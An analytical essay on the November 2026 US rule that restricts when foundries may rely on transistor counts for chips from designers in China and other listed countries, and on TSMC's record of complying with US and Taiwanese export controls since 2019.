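Under the 2025 rule, an approved or authorized designer could overcome the presumption with its own datasheet. Other designers needed a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company. Lee (2026) reports in *US Closes 'Fast Track' for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia* (Electronic Times, South Korea) that foundries can no longer use either the datasheet or the count if the designer is located in an affected country or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one.

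The affected countries are those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 of the US export regulations, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns and has long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the five added countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

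A designer is disqualified if it fails either test. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany fails because of its parent, and a German company's subsidiary in Malaysia fails because of its location.

Affected designers can still seek approved or authorized status, but many don't qualify. Authorized designers must come from certain country groups, and none of the five added countries is in those groups, so a company based in one of them has to apply for approval. A Chinese company cannot obtain either status. The table assumes that the designer and its ultimate parent are in the same place.

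| Designer's home | Authorized status | Approved status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Japan or South Korea | Available for now | On application | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No | On application | No |
| China | No | No | No |

The difference between the first two rows will matter more after 31 December 2026, the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval. A Taiwanese company that misses the deadline can still rely on a transistor count, but a Singaporean company has no alternative.

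The presumption is not itself a ban, because whether the foundry needs a licence still depends on the chip's destination and recipient. On a plain reading, a Malaysian designer could have its dies made and packaged in Taiwan and sell the finished chips in Europe without a licence, though it would need one to ship them to Malaysia. Chips going to American-owned companies in the five added countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. A Chinese designer lacks this flexibility, because the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

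A designer's position can also change without any action on its part. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Because the rule describes the affected designers as those in places that "face a license requirement" for AI chips, designers in a newly added country would probably lose the count too.

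The rule also limits when foundries can rely on transistor counts from approved packaging companies. Lee reports that six of the 24 companies on the original list are South Korean, including Samsung, Doosan Tesna and Nepes, and that small designers without approved status were the main users of the counts. A foundry can rely on Nepes's count for a Taiwanese designer's chip but not for an identical chip from a Singaporean designer. BIS has not removed these companies from its list or suggested that their counts are inaccurate.

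### Eighteen months of doubt about the older rule

The count was tested only briefly, and in confused conditions, before BIS restricted it. Presuming that a chip is a controlled accelerator has little effect unless controlled accelerators need a licence, and from May 2025 it was unclear when they did.

The trouble came from a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Since November 2023, suppliers had needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into the new system. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system's requirements, and companies could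 not tell whether the older requirement still applied. So a foundry might presume that a chip was a controlled accelerator and still conclude that it needed no licence to send the chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

Lawyers disagreed with BIS about whether an agency could set aside a regulation by announcement. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, even though BIS had promised companies it would not apply it.

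BIS issued guidance on 31 May confirming that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied worldwide. FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out two gaps. Companies that had bought controlled products without a licence could keep using them until further notice, and the guidance did not mention chip producers' duty to check that their orders were not reaching Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The think tank acknowledged that nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese companies through the loophole. Orders to Southeast Asia had surged over the previous year, but a boom in data centre construction there could explain much of that increase.

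The missing reference to chip producers worried members of both parties in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 July that a loophole related to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule "remains open today", and demanded documents under the Export Control Reform Act (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The committee's 23 July announcement of the letter stressed her complaint that Kessler had failed to confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

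Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised the same problem in August. In a letter, he thanked Kessler for the May guidance and asked BIS to make clear that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule remained in effect, according to the committee's *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026). He requested a staff briefing by 31 August on BIS's plans to clarify the rule, and asked whether BIS had found any chips diverted because companies were not observing it.

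BIS does not appear to have published an answer to that last question, which matters for judging the November rule. If accelerators reached China during this period because foundries thought they needed no licence, the leak doesn't show how well transistor counting works. If foundries counted correctly and accelerators still got through, BIS had a good reason to change the test.

The November rule removed the doubt about whether the presumption was still in force. It formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, restored the country-based licence requirements, and amended the presumption, which would make little sense if the presumption had lapsed. But the foundry provisions attracted little official attention. BIS (2026) announced a measure on remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres, which it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed.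 The announcement did not mention foundries, and neither did Moolenaar's statement welcoming the rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### Suspended orders

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on 19 November, giving foundries three days to prepare. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. This probably didn't help a designer whose wafers were halfway through production, since an advanced chip takes months to make.

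The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. A Reuters report, which The Straits Times ran the next day as *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), gives more detail about TSMC, mostly from unnamed people. TSMC said only that it "is aware of and will comply with" the new regulations as applicable, and that it doesn't comment on market rumours.

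Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC gave instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. They had also seen guidance that generally limits Chinese designers to the 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips that neither use high-bandwidth memory nor need advanced packaging.

The limit on process nodes follows from the rule, because the presumption does not cover TSMC's 28-nanometre and 40-nanometre chips, which have flat transistors. The conditions on memory and packaging seem to go further than the presumption requires. TSMC may want to prevent a designer from joining many older dies into one powerful product, or from adding an advanced die from another foundry. Either precaution would be sensible, since TSMC had already made dies for Sophgo.

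The guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. These checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. A California start-up with a large Chinese investor can therefore expect questions about its ownership, even though the rule still lets it rely on transistor counts.

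Another Reuters source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November. The Commerce Department's November 2024 letter to TSMC should have stopped such orders. The designers might have kept their chips below the transistor limit, or ordered through companies outside China. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, this account is the best available evidence that accelerators were getting past the older checks.

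The suspensions also threaten products unrelated to data centres. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among those at risk, because the presumption starts at 16/14 nanometres, a technology about ten years old. According to a summary in the article, foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications. That was already true for unlisted designers under the 2025 rule, but in November the affected ones also lost the option of having someone else measure their chips.

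The Straits Times reports that China's government has warned the United States of retaliation. The rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still exempt some of the simpler chips.

### Small accelerators and old phone chips

The argument for the change is that a foundry can count a chip's transistors correctly and still be deceived. Lee describes the scheme that the rule aims to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI product into chips that each have fewer transistors than the limit, and order them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. The scheme requires lying about who is buying the chips and what they will do with them, but not about the size of a die.

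A single chip can also be a powerful accelerator while staying below the limit of 30 billion transistors, even on an old process. Groq, an American company, designed a 14-nanometre chip with about 27 billion transistors. According to Groq's specifications, it performs up to 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 750 × 8, or 6,000, well above the 4,800 at which category 3A090.a applies. If an unlisted designer had ordered the same chip, a correct transistor count would have removed the presumption. Groq's chip is good evidence that BIS was right not to treat 14-nanometre chips as harmless just because the process is old.

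The change would require licences for some chips that are clearly not data-centre accelerators. Apple's A10, the processor in the iPhone 7, has 3.3 billion transistors, about a ninth of the limit, and TSMC made it with a 16-nanometre process in 2016. Apple is an approved designer, so the change would not affect it. But a Chinese company that wanted a similar chip for a car's dashboard would now need a licence. Under the 2025 rule, the foundry could have cleared the chip with a simple estimate.

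BIS could have chosen a policy between these two. For example, it could have set a stricter limit for the designers it trusted least, at the ten billion transistors that the Semiconductor Industry Association had proposed for a general exemption. This would have cleared a chip like the A10 and stopped one like Groq's. A buyer could still have linked hundreds of small chips on circuit boards, but this is slower and less efficient than using large accelerators, and the size of the order would give the foundry another reason to ask questions.

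BIS justifies the change in the rule's summary by saying that it provides "critical oversight over companies headquartered in certain countries". This makes most sense as an argument for having US officials examine the chips, since orders from a designer without any other route must now go through a licence application. If BIS approves car and television chips quickly, their designers will face some paperwork and delay. If it refuses them or takes a year to answer, the rule will come close to banning advanced manufacturing for Chinese companies. BIS's 2025 estimate of 375 extra licence applications a year can't be used to predict the new workload, because BIS assumed then that unlisted designers could use the count.

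The headquarters test also has a weakness, because a designer can hide who owns it more easily than it can hide the size of a die. The table compares the two versions of the rule for several kinds of order.

| Order | 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large accelerator for an openly Chinese designer | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Accelerator with fewer than 30 billion transistors for an openly Chinese designer | Could pass the count | Licence needed |
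| Simple car chip for an openly Chinese designer | Passes the count | Licence needed |
| Accelerator for a Chinese front company posing as an authorized Taiwanese designer | Could pass with a false datasheet | Could pass with a false datasheet |

Sophgo's order would probably have been in the first row, so applying the 2025 rule would have been enough for TSMC to stop it.

As the last row shows, a Malaysian company cannot clear its chip with a measurement by Samsung, but a Taiwanese company can clear one with a datasheet it wrote itself. This makes sense only if a designer's country is a better guide to the chip than the chip's dimensions. BIS has some grounds for thinking so, because it has seen repeated attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries, and authorized designers at least appear in foundries' reports. But the organisers of a front company can choose where to register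 it, and excluding designers in Singapore and Malaysia gives them a reason to try Taiwan or Japan. This may be why TSMC reportedly checks intermediaries there too.

### What the foundry no longer has to examine

When designers are excluded by headquarters, the foundry has less need to analyse their chips. It does not have to use software to count the transistors in a layout file or decide whether to accept a count close to the limit. This should help keep designs confidential, but that is of little use to a designer if no advanced foundry will make its chip. If the designer applies for a licence, it or the foundry will have to describe the chip to the US government, which may learn more than it would have from a statement that the transistor count was below 30 billion.

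The rule also removes some of the foundry's discretion over chips but leaves it with difficult decisions about owners. The formal test is where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Suppose a Japanese designer has no parent company, but a Chinese investor holds 30% of its shares and appoints two of its directors. The designer passes the test, yet the investor might have enough influence to order a chip for someone in China. TSMC's staff would have to decide whether to accept the order, ask for more documents or wait for advice from BIS. Two foundries could easily choose differently, just as they could when a transistor estimate was slightly above the limit.

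The greatest loss is in equal treatment. Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese designer was already worse off than a Taiwanese one, because it could never become approved or authorized. But if a foundry refused its chip for having 35 billion transistors, it could cut the design to 29 billion and resubmit it, and the foundry could apply the same limit to unlisted designers from any country. Since November, the only change to the chip that helps is moving it to a much older process. The foundry has to give two designers different answers about identical chips because their owners are in different countries.

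TSMC can reasonably say that US law requires this and that it would have kept checking each chip if it could, but that does not explain all of the reported guidance. If no rule requires a licence for a 28-nanometre chip and TSMC refuses it because it needs advanced packaging, the decision is TSMC's own. That may be prudent, since BIS can punish a foundry for a shipment that turns out to contain an accelerator, while refusing a harmless order carries no fine.

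## TSMC between the United States and China since 2020

In 2019 TSMC was much less cautious. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List that May, TSMC kept making chips for Huawei because it judged that they contained too little American technology by value for the listing to cover them. TSMC's spokeswoman confirmed that Mark Liu, then chairman, discussed Huawei with Commerce Department officials during a US trip that year, but she did not elaborate.

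Liu also resisted requests to build an advanced factory in the United States. Culpan writes that Liu cited the cost, though the harder problem was probably staffing and running a plant so far from TSMC's research base. Culpan thought Liu could afford to refuse on both counts, because American chip designers had no better foundry to use and Chinese designers could not place enough orders to fill TSMC's factories. He also guessed that TSMC might eventually offer to build an American plant as "an appeasement move," and the company announced one six months later.

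### The Huawei cutoff

In mid-May 2020 TSMC said it would spend $12 billion on a factory in Arizona. Within hours, the Commerce Department issued the rule that would end TSMC's business with Huawei, according to *Semiconductors are a weapon in the U.S.-China trade war* (Barrett, 2020).

The May rule applied to chips designed by Huawei or its design arm, HiSilicon, if a foundry made them with specified US technology. TSMC could still finish chips that were in production on 15 May, as long as it shipped them within 120 days. Nikkei Asia reported within days that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei. At the shareholders' meeting on 9 June, Liu said that TSMC was studying the restrictions and hoped to see the matter resolved, according to TechCentral's *TSMC confident of replacing Huawei orders lost to US curbs* (2020).

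The rule stopped Huawei from ordering chips of its own design, but Huawei could still buy standard phone processors from a company such as MediaTek, which might have them made at TSMC. On 17 August the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips made for Huawei regardless of who had designed them. Earlier that month, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had said that production of the company's own high-end phone processors would end in mid-September.

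TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* states that the company has shipped nothing to Huawei since 15 September 2020, and gives compliance with the law as the reason. TSMC kept shipping for almost the whole grace period. It could have stopped in May 2020, or in 2019 when US officials were reportedly asking for restraint, if it had wanted to please Washington.

Huawei was TSMC's largest customer after Apple, accounting for 13% of its revenue according to Barrett and about 14% according to TechCentral. TSMC's revenue in 2019 was about $35 billion, so Huawei was worth nearly $5 billion a year. Barrett puts TSMC's sales in mainland China that year at $7 billion, which means Huawei accounted for roughly two-thirds of TSMC's Chinese business.

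Liu had told shareholders that other customers would want the capacity, but he would not say how quickly they could fill it. They filled it almost at once. TSMC's quarterly reports show that Chinese customers' share of revenue fell from 22% in the third quarter of 2020 to 6% in the fourth, while North America's rose from 59% to 73%. Total revenue still grew about 4% in dollars.

TSMC was lucky with the timing. Apple launched its first 5G iPhones that autumn, and people were buying computers to work at home during the pandemic. Huawei had also hurried to stockpile chips before the deadline, which made the third quarter unusually strong. But because the ban cost TSMC so little, its compliance is weak evidence of its loyalties. It would probably have complied whether it wanted to keep Huawei as a customer or was glad to lose it.

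### Chinese customers' share of revenue

TSMC assigns revenue to regions mainly by where the customer has its headquarters. Revenue from an iPhone processor counts as North American even if Apple sells the phone in Shanghai, and an order from a Chinese-owned company based in Singapore may not count as Chinese. The annual figures below come from TSMC's annual reports and its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Dolphin Research (2026), a Chinese investment research firm. The values in the last column up to 2025 are calculated from the rounded percentages.

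| Period | North America | China | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60% | 20% | $35 billion | about $7 billion |
| 2020 | 62% | 17% | $46 billion | about $8 billion |
| 2021 | 65% | 10% | $57 billion | about $6 billion |
| 2022 | 68% | 11% | $76 billion | about $8 billion |
| 2023 | 68% | 12% | $69 billion | about $8 billion |
| 2024 | 70% | 11% | $90 billion | about $10 billion |
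| 2025 | 75% | 9% | $122 billion | about $11 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 78% | 6% | $40 billion | about $2.4 billion |

TSMC sold more to Chinese customers in dollar terms in 2025 than before the Huawei ban, even though China's share of its revenue has fallen. Its sales to Chinese customers other than Huawei have grown about fivefold, from a little over $2 billion in 2019. Higher prices explain some of this growth. So do Sophgo's orders, which probably went to Huawei, but those were worth only about $500 million in total.

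China's share of TSMC's revenue fell after 2023 mainly because orders from American designers grew faster, especially for AI chips. North America's share reached 79% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Q3 Net Profit Beats Expectations* (Zhang, 2026). TSMC's revenue from China has been roughly flat in 2026, while its total revenue has grown quickly.

TSMC's managers have seemed relaxed about their limited access to China. According to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), they expected AI demand to grow dramatically despite it. In 2019 Liu had to weigh the loss of a customer that bought about one wafer in seven. His successor, C.C. Wei, can lose every remaining Chinese customer and still have a larger business than a year earlier, so he has little financial reason to argue with Washington on their behalf.

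### Dropped customers and the law

To understand why TSMC stopped serving a customer, one has to compare what it did with what the law required at the time, because the reason can't be inferred from revenue.

In April 2021 the United States added Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, to the Entity List over its alleged work on military supercomputers. The entry did not carry the footnote that BIS had used for Huawei, so as written it did not cover chips made in Taiwan with little American content. The South China Morning Post still reported that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Phytium. If the report was right, TSMC probably did more than the rules required, and more than it had done with Huawei in 2019, when the legal position was similar. Its lawyers may have had unpublished reasons.

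According to Bloomberg, TSMC suspended production for Biren, a Chinese designer of AI accelerators, in October 2022, just after BIS introduced performance limits. TSMC had not yet decided whether Biren's chips exceeded those limits. The rule covered only chips that did, so the suspension went further than the rule required, but a foundry that ships chips before checking them risks a violation. BIS added Biren to the Entity List a year later, which made the refusal compulsory.

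| Date | Customer | US legal basis | TSMC's response | Compared with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Huawei | Entity List, without cover for most foreign-made chips | Kept supplying | As required |
| 2020 | Huawei | Foreign direct product rule | Stopped at the deadline | As required |
| 2021 | Phytium | Entity List, without Huawei's footnote | Reportedly refused new orders | Probably more |
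| 2022 | Biren | Performance limits | Reportedly paused before classifying the chips | More, at first |
| 2023–24 | Sophgo | Huawei ban and performance limits | Made the dies until October 2024 | Possibly less |
| November 2024 | Chinese AI designers | Letter from the Commerce Department | Told to stop advanced AI chips | As required, if it fully complied |
| November 2026 | Chinese designers at 16 nanometres and below | November 2026 rule | Reportedly suspended orders and limited some older chips | As required, and in part more |

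TSMC has not become steadily stricter about enforcing export controls. Its worst apparent failure, the Sophgo case, came after it had been careful with Phytium and Biren. It seems to have been strict with companies already in the news and less alert to a little-known one. This looks more like ordinary legal caution than a plan to help the United States, although the effect on a Chinese designer that loses its foundry is much the same.

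TSMC depends on American machines, which gives it a reason to refuse orders that might violate US export controls. Almost all of these orders come from Chinese customers, because the controls mainly target China.

### Taiwan's own controls

TSMC faces restrictions from Taiwan as well as the United States. Taiwan limited what its chipmakers could build in China long before Huawei became an issue. A company needed government approval for a large factory there, and the technology had to be at least one generation behind what the company used in Taiwan. TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which Taiwan approved in 2016, was designed for 16-nanometre chips while TSMC prepared to make 10-nanometre ones in Taiwan.

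Taiwan had no comparable ban on sales to Huawei in 2019 or 2020. When the Financial Times reported that US officials were asking Taiwan to restrain TSMC, a cabinet spokeswoman denied the report. Culpan took the denial "with a pinch of salt", but he also found it hard to believe that Taiwan's government could tell its largest company what to do.

In June 2025, Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list for strategic high-tech goods, among 601 additions from several countries. On paper, Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export controlled goods to any entity on the list.

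Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC made almost no difference to TSMC's sales, because TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei almost five years earlier and SMIC is its competitor. The listing mattered more to Taiwanese companies that supply materials, equipment and construction services to Chinese chipmakers. But it changed TSMC's legal position. If Washington lifted its ban on Huawei, perhaps as part of a trade deal, TSMC would still need Taipei's permission to resume shipments.

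Taiwan had its own reasons for acting, even without American advice, because China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. But the listing came after the Sophgo affair, which had embarrassed Taiwan as well as TSMC, and during trade negotiations with the United States. The affair and the negotiations probably both influenced the timing.

"Not taking sides" is an odd promise for a Taiwanese company. TSMC can perhaps be neutral between the United States and China in a trade dispute, but not between China and Taiwan, where it has most of its factories and employees. In the Sophgo case, TSMC notified both Taipei, its home government, to which it had a legal duty, and Washington, on which it depended for its machines.

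Taiwan's rules also restrain TSMC's move to the United States. Officials in Taipei said in late 2025 that plants abroad should stay two generations behind those at home. Such a rule would limit what TSMC can make in Arizona, regardless of what the White House wants.

### Arizona

TSMC has repeatedly raised its planned investment in Arizona since 2020. The plan began at $12 billion and reached $65 billion by April 2024, after the Biden administration pledged up to $6.6 billion in support, according to NPR. It rose to $165 billion in March 2025 (Manufacturing Dive, 2026), and Zhang puts it at $265 billion by October 2026.

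Observers disagreed from the beginning about what the plant meant. Alex Capri, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Barrett that it was "a concession" to gain political leverage in Washington. Bryan Mercurio, a trade lawyer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Quartz that it had to be a token gesture, because TSMC would not risk all its Chinese customers for a symbolic move. Bernstein analysts expected the plant to bring in only 3–4% of TSMC's revenue, which supported Mercurio's view at the time. His view is harder to defend now that TSMC has committed $265 billion.

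Rupert Hammond-Chambers, who heads the US-Taiwan Business Council, saw TSMC's decision to build a plant in Arizona as strategic. In *The Strategic Importance of the TSMC Arizona Investment* (2021), which he wrote on the day of the announcement, he described TSMC as "doubling down" on its relationship with the United States and expected the plant to supply the Pentagon and defence contractors. He noted that TSMC had hired a senior lobbyist in Washington in 2019, after years in which Taiwanese companies had mostly avoided American politics. His organisation promotes business between the United States and Taiwan, so he was likely to see the decision this way. But the hiring is evidence that TSMC was preparing to deal with Washington before the Huawei rule forced it to.

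When NPR asked Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, whether pressure from the Trump administration had played a part in the company's expansion, he said it was all because of "customers' demand." Wei said in January 2026 that overseas plants also depended on "a necessary level of government support."

Both explanations can be true, because the US government has helped to create the demand. An American designer that fears tariffs on imported chips has a good commercial reason to ask for chips made in Arizona. In January 2026 Focus Taiwan noted foreign media reports that Taiwan had negotiated a cut in the basic US tariff on its goods from 20% to 15%, in exchange for more TSMC capacity in the United States. If so, Taiwan's government was using TSMC's factories to bargain over trade, and TSMC could hardly treat their location as a matter between itself and its customers.

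TSMC's Arizona plant became profitable in 2025, earning NT$16.1 billion after a loss of NT$14.3 billion the year before, according to TrendForce. That is less than 1% of TSMC's net profit for the year, so the political benefits of being in Arizona may for now be worth more than the earnings.

TSMC's other new sites are in Japan and Germany, both US allies. According to TSMC, the Kumamoto plant will offer processes down to 3 nanometres, while the Dresden plant will make 28/22- and 16/12-nanometre chips. Subsidies and nearby customers, such as carmakers, explain these choices without reference to China. Most of TSMC's expansion is still in Taiwan. Zhang's *TSMC Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Wei planned 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

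### Nanjing

TSMC's Nanjing plant is the main physical evidence that the company has not simply sided with the United States. TrendForce reports that the plant makes about 20,000 wafers a month at 16/12 nanometres and 40,000 at 28/22, or roughly 3% of TSMC's capacity, though TSMC's own total of more than 17 million wafers a year would put the share at about 4%. The plant uses old technology, and it is small partly because two governments outside China have limited its growth.

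Since October 2022, US rules have required licences for American equipment and parts going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below. TSMC first relied on temporary permission, then became a "validated end-user", which let suppliers send eligible items to its Nanjing factory without applying for a licence each time. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* describes this authorisation as permanent but also says it might not last.

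TSMC's Nanjing plant held validated end-user status for less than two years before the US government withdrew it, effective at the end of 2025. At the start of 2026, TSMC announced that it had received a one-year licence, which would keep the plant running without interruption. TSMC now has to reapply every year, and each application gives US officials a chance to set conditions.

The Nanjing plant is weaker evidence of TSMC's independence because it needs American permission each year to operate, so it does not offset the plant in Arizona. But TSMC chose to apply for that permission when it could have sold the plant or let it run down. It did exactly what the law required and kept as much of its Chinese business as the licence allowed.

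The November 2026 rule may also take away some of that business. The rule presumes that chips made with certain processes are AI accelerators if their designer is Chinese, and about a third of Nanjing's wafers use those processes. If the plant's 16-nanometre customers are mostly local makers of car and consumer chips, TSMC may have permission to run the production lines but not to supply the companies that use them.

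### From "everybody's foundry" to compliance

In June 2020, TSMC's executives were still calling the company "everybody's foundry." TechCentral compared it to Switzerland and noted that it supplied both Huawei and the American military. TSMC could remain neutral in this way as long as both were allowed to buy from it.

Liu also complained to Barrett that the free flow of knowledge and trade, on which TSMC's work relied, had "no doubt been suppressed." He did not say by whom, but the interview was about the Huawei ban. In the same interview, he played down the loss of Huawei's business, saying that Huawei was one big customer but "we have 499 customers."

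TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who invented the neutral foundry, took a different line after he retired. At a ceremony in Arizona in December 2022, he said that globalisation and free trade were almost dead. A few months later he said that he supported US efforts to slow China's progress in chips. Chang no longer ran the company, so his opinion was not its policy.

His successors have become more guarded. Liu repeated in 2024 that TSMC could not take sides. In March 2025 Wei stood beside President Trump at the White House to announce another $100 billion for Arizona, and seven months later Huang told NPR that the company didn't know politics. Asked about the United States in October 2026, Wei talked about business, confirming that TSMC was looking at sites in Texas and saying it had no intention of leaving opportunities to others. When BIS restricted its Chinese customers the following month,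 TSMC said only that it would comply.

TSMC now claims less in public than it did in 2020, when it said that it served everybody and regretted that trade had become less free. It now mostly declines to discuss politics, a position that is easier to maintain because it does not commit the company to anything. But companies choose such words carefully, and a chairman who criticised export controls in 2026 could easily make the company's next licence harder to get, so the change is better evidence of pressure on TSMC than of a change in its views.

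### Views from Beijing and Chinese industry

Chinese officials have mostly blamed the United States and Taiwan's government, rather than TSMC, for the company's actions. In May 2020 the foreign ministry told Washington to stop suppressing Huawei. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported that China was ready to retaliate against Apple, Qualcomm, Cisco and Boeing. TSMC was not on the list. China had good reason to leave it alone, since Xiaomi, Lenovo and many others still depended on TSMC's chips.

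Barrett suggests a connection with the Chinese fighter jets that flew into Taiwan's airspace eight times in June 2020, putting pressure on the island where TSMC is based. That is possible, but China had many other disputes with Taiwan at the time, so the flights are weak evidence of how China saw TSMC.

The most serious threat to TSMC was a blocking statute that China adopted in January 2021, which lets Chinese companies seek compensation if another company's compliance with foreign laws harms them. TSMC mentioned the statute as a risk in its annual reports for 2020 and 2024. Huawei would be an obvious claimant, but it does not appear to have sued, and TSMC says that such measures had not materially affected its results. Because China has not enforced the statute against it, TSMC has been able to say that it follows the law without specifying which country's. Enforcement would have forced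 it to choose openly between two countries' laws.

Chinese officials were harsher about TSMC's investment in Arizona. After the company raised its planned investment there by $100 billion in 2025, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office accused Taiwan's ruling party of giving away the island's chip industry in return for American support. Some Chinese commentators joke that TSMC should be renamed "American Semiconductor". In this account, TSMC is a Chinese asset that Taiwan's government is handing to a foreign power, and the company's managers have little say.

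Chinese industry has not always welcomed TSMC. When TSMC announced an expansion in Nanjing in 2021, the analyst Xiang Ligang called on the authorities to stop it, arguing that TSMC would use cheap chips to crush Chinese manufacturers. SMIC and its investors may also benefit when TSMC turns away a Chinese designer, because the designer loses its supplier and becomes a potential customer for SMIC. Two months after the United States acted against Huawei, SMIC raised $6.6 billion in Shanghai, on top of $2.5 billion in state money.

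### Obedience, alignment and permitted customers

TSMC could be neutral in intent and merely obeying the law. This fits its behaviour towards Huawei very well, since it resisted informal pressure, kept shipping until the deadline and said it hoped to continue. It also fits the growth in its other Chinese business up to 2025 and its efforts to keep its Nanjing fab open.

TSMC obeys the United States more readily than China. It treats US export rules as binding even when they hurt its Chinese customers, but treats China's blocking statute as a risk to disclose. It has reportedly refused Chinese chip designers in doubtful cases, but is not known to have turned away an American designer to avoid trouble with Beijing. Fear of losing American chipmaking machines explains this pattern, so the pattern does not prove that TSMC wants the United States to win.

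TSMC may have aligned itself with Washington by choice, because it was in its interest. The best evidence is its decision to build in Arizona, along with the lobbyist it hired in 2019. TSMC has gained subsidies, goodwill and proximity to the customers who provide nearly four-fifths of its revenue. No law required it to build there, although tariffs and political pressure made it harder to refuse.

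Alignment with the United States explains where TSMC builds its factories much better than it explains which customers TSMC serves. If TSMC had chosen the American side, it would probably have dropped the Chinese customers it was still allowed to keep, or at least stopped seeking more business from them. Instead, it sold them more almost every year from 2021 to 2025. In November 2026, it reportedly refused to make some older chips for Chinese designers, although the rules do not clearly cover this work. That refusal is the strongest evidence of alignment, but caution could explain it equally well.

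TSMC is best described as neutral among the customers that governments allow it to serve. It took orders from a Chinese phone designer as readily as from an American one while both were legal, and stopped taking the Chinese designer's orders when they became illegal. Until recently, the limits applied mainly to particular companies and to chips with certain capabilities, so most Chinese designers were permitted customers. The November 2026 rule excluded many of them because of where they or their owners are based.

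TSMC's handling of licensed orders will be a better test of its neutrality than its statements. If BIS allows a Chinese carmaker's supplier to order a 16-nanometre chip and TSMC makes it on its usual terms, TSMC is neutral among permitted customers. If it keeps refusing orders that Washington has approved, it will appear to have taken a side, though a lack of factory capacity could also explain the refusals, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

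## Does policing weaken trust? The argument premise by premise

A critic of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule could argue that it damages the business it regulates. The argument has four premises:

1. Designers hand over their files because they rely on the foundry's neutrality.
2. Policing breaches the kind of neutrality they rely on.
3. Designers notice the breach and mind it.
4. They can respond by moving to another foundry or by holding back designs.

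If all four premises are true, foundries that police their customers will lose orders or information. If one is false for some group of designers, that group will carry on much as before, even if it dislikes the rule. The premises need to be checked for each group because customers' positions differ too much to generalize. Nvidia and MediaTek are approved designers. A start-up in Taiwan or Germany is not on the approved list but can still get authorized status for now. A Chinese designer can be neither approved nor authorized.

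| Premise | Approved designers | Start-ups in allied countries | Chinese designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rely on neutrality | Yes, mainly on secrecy | Yes, on secrecy and fair access | Yes, mainly on access whatever governments do |
| Policing breaches it | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
| They notice and mind | Little sign of it | Unknown | Yes |
| They can leave or hold back | To a small extent | Hardly | Mainly by moving to SMIC, which is nearly full |

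### What designers rely on

Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, told NPR that the company concentrates on technology leadership, manufacturing excellence and "the customers' trust". He said that the pure-play model had helped to build that trust. Huang has an interest in promoting TSMC, but Apple's departure from Samsung suggests that at least one very large customer also cared about trust.

One objection is that designers want good yields and would use the best factory whoever owned it. Samsung sells its own chips and phones and still attracts outside designers. *Samsung and TSMC Halt Some Advanced Chip Shipments to China* (Park, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Kunlun, the chip business of the search company Baidu. But neither competes with Samsung in phones. Their orders suggest that a foundry's promise not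 to compete matters less to designers when the foundry doesn't sell products like theirs, but they are little evidence of how much designers care about secrecy.

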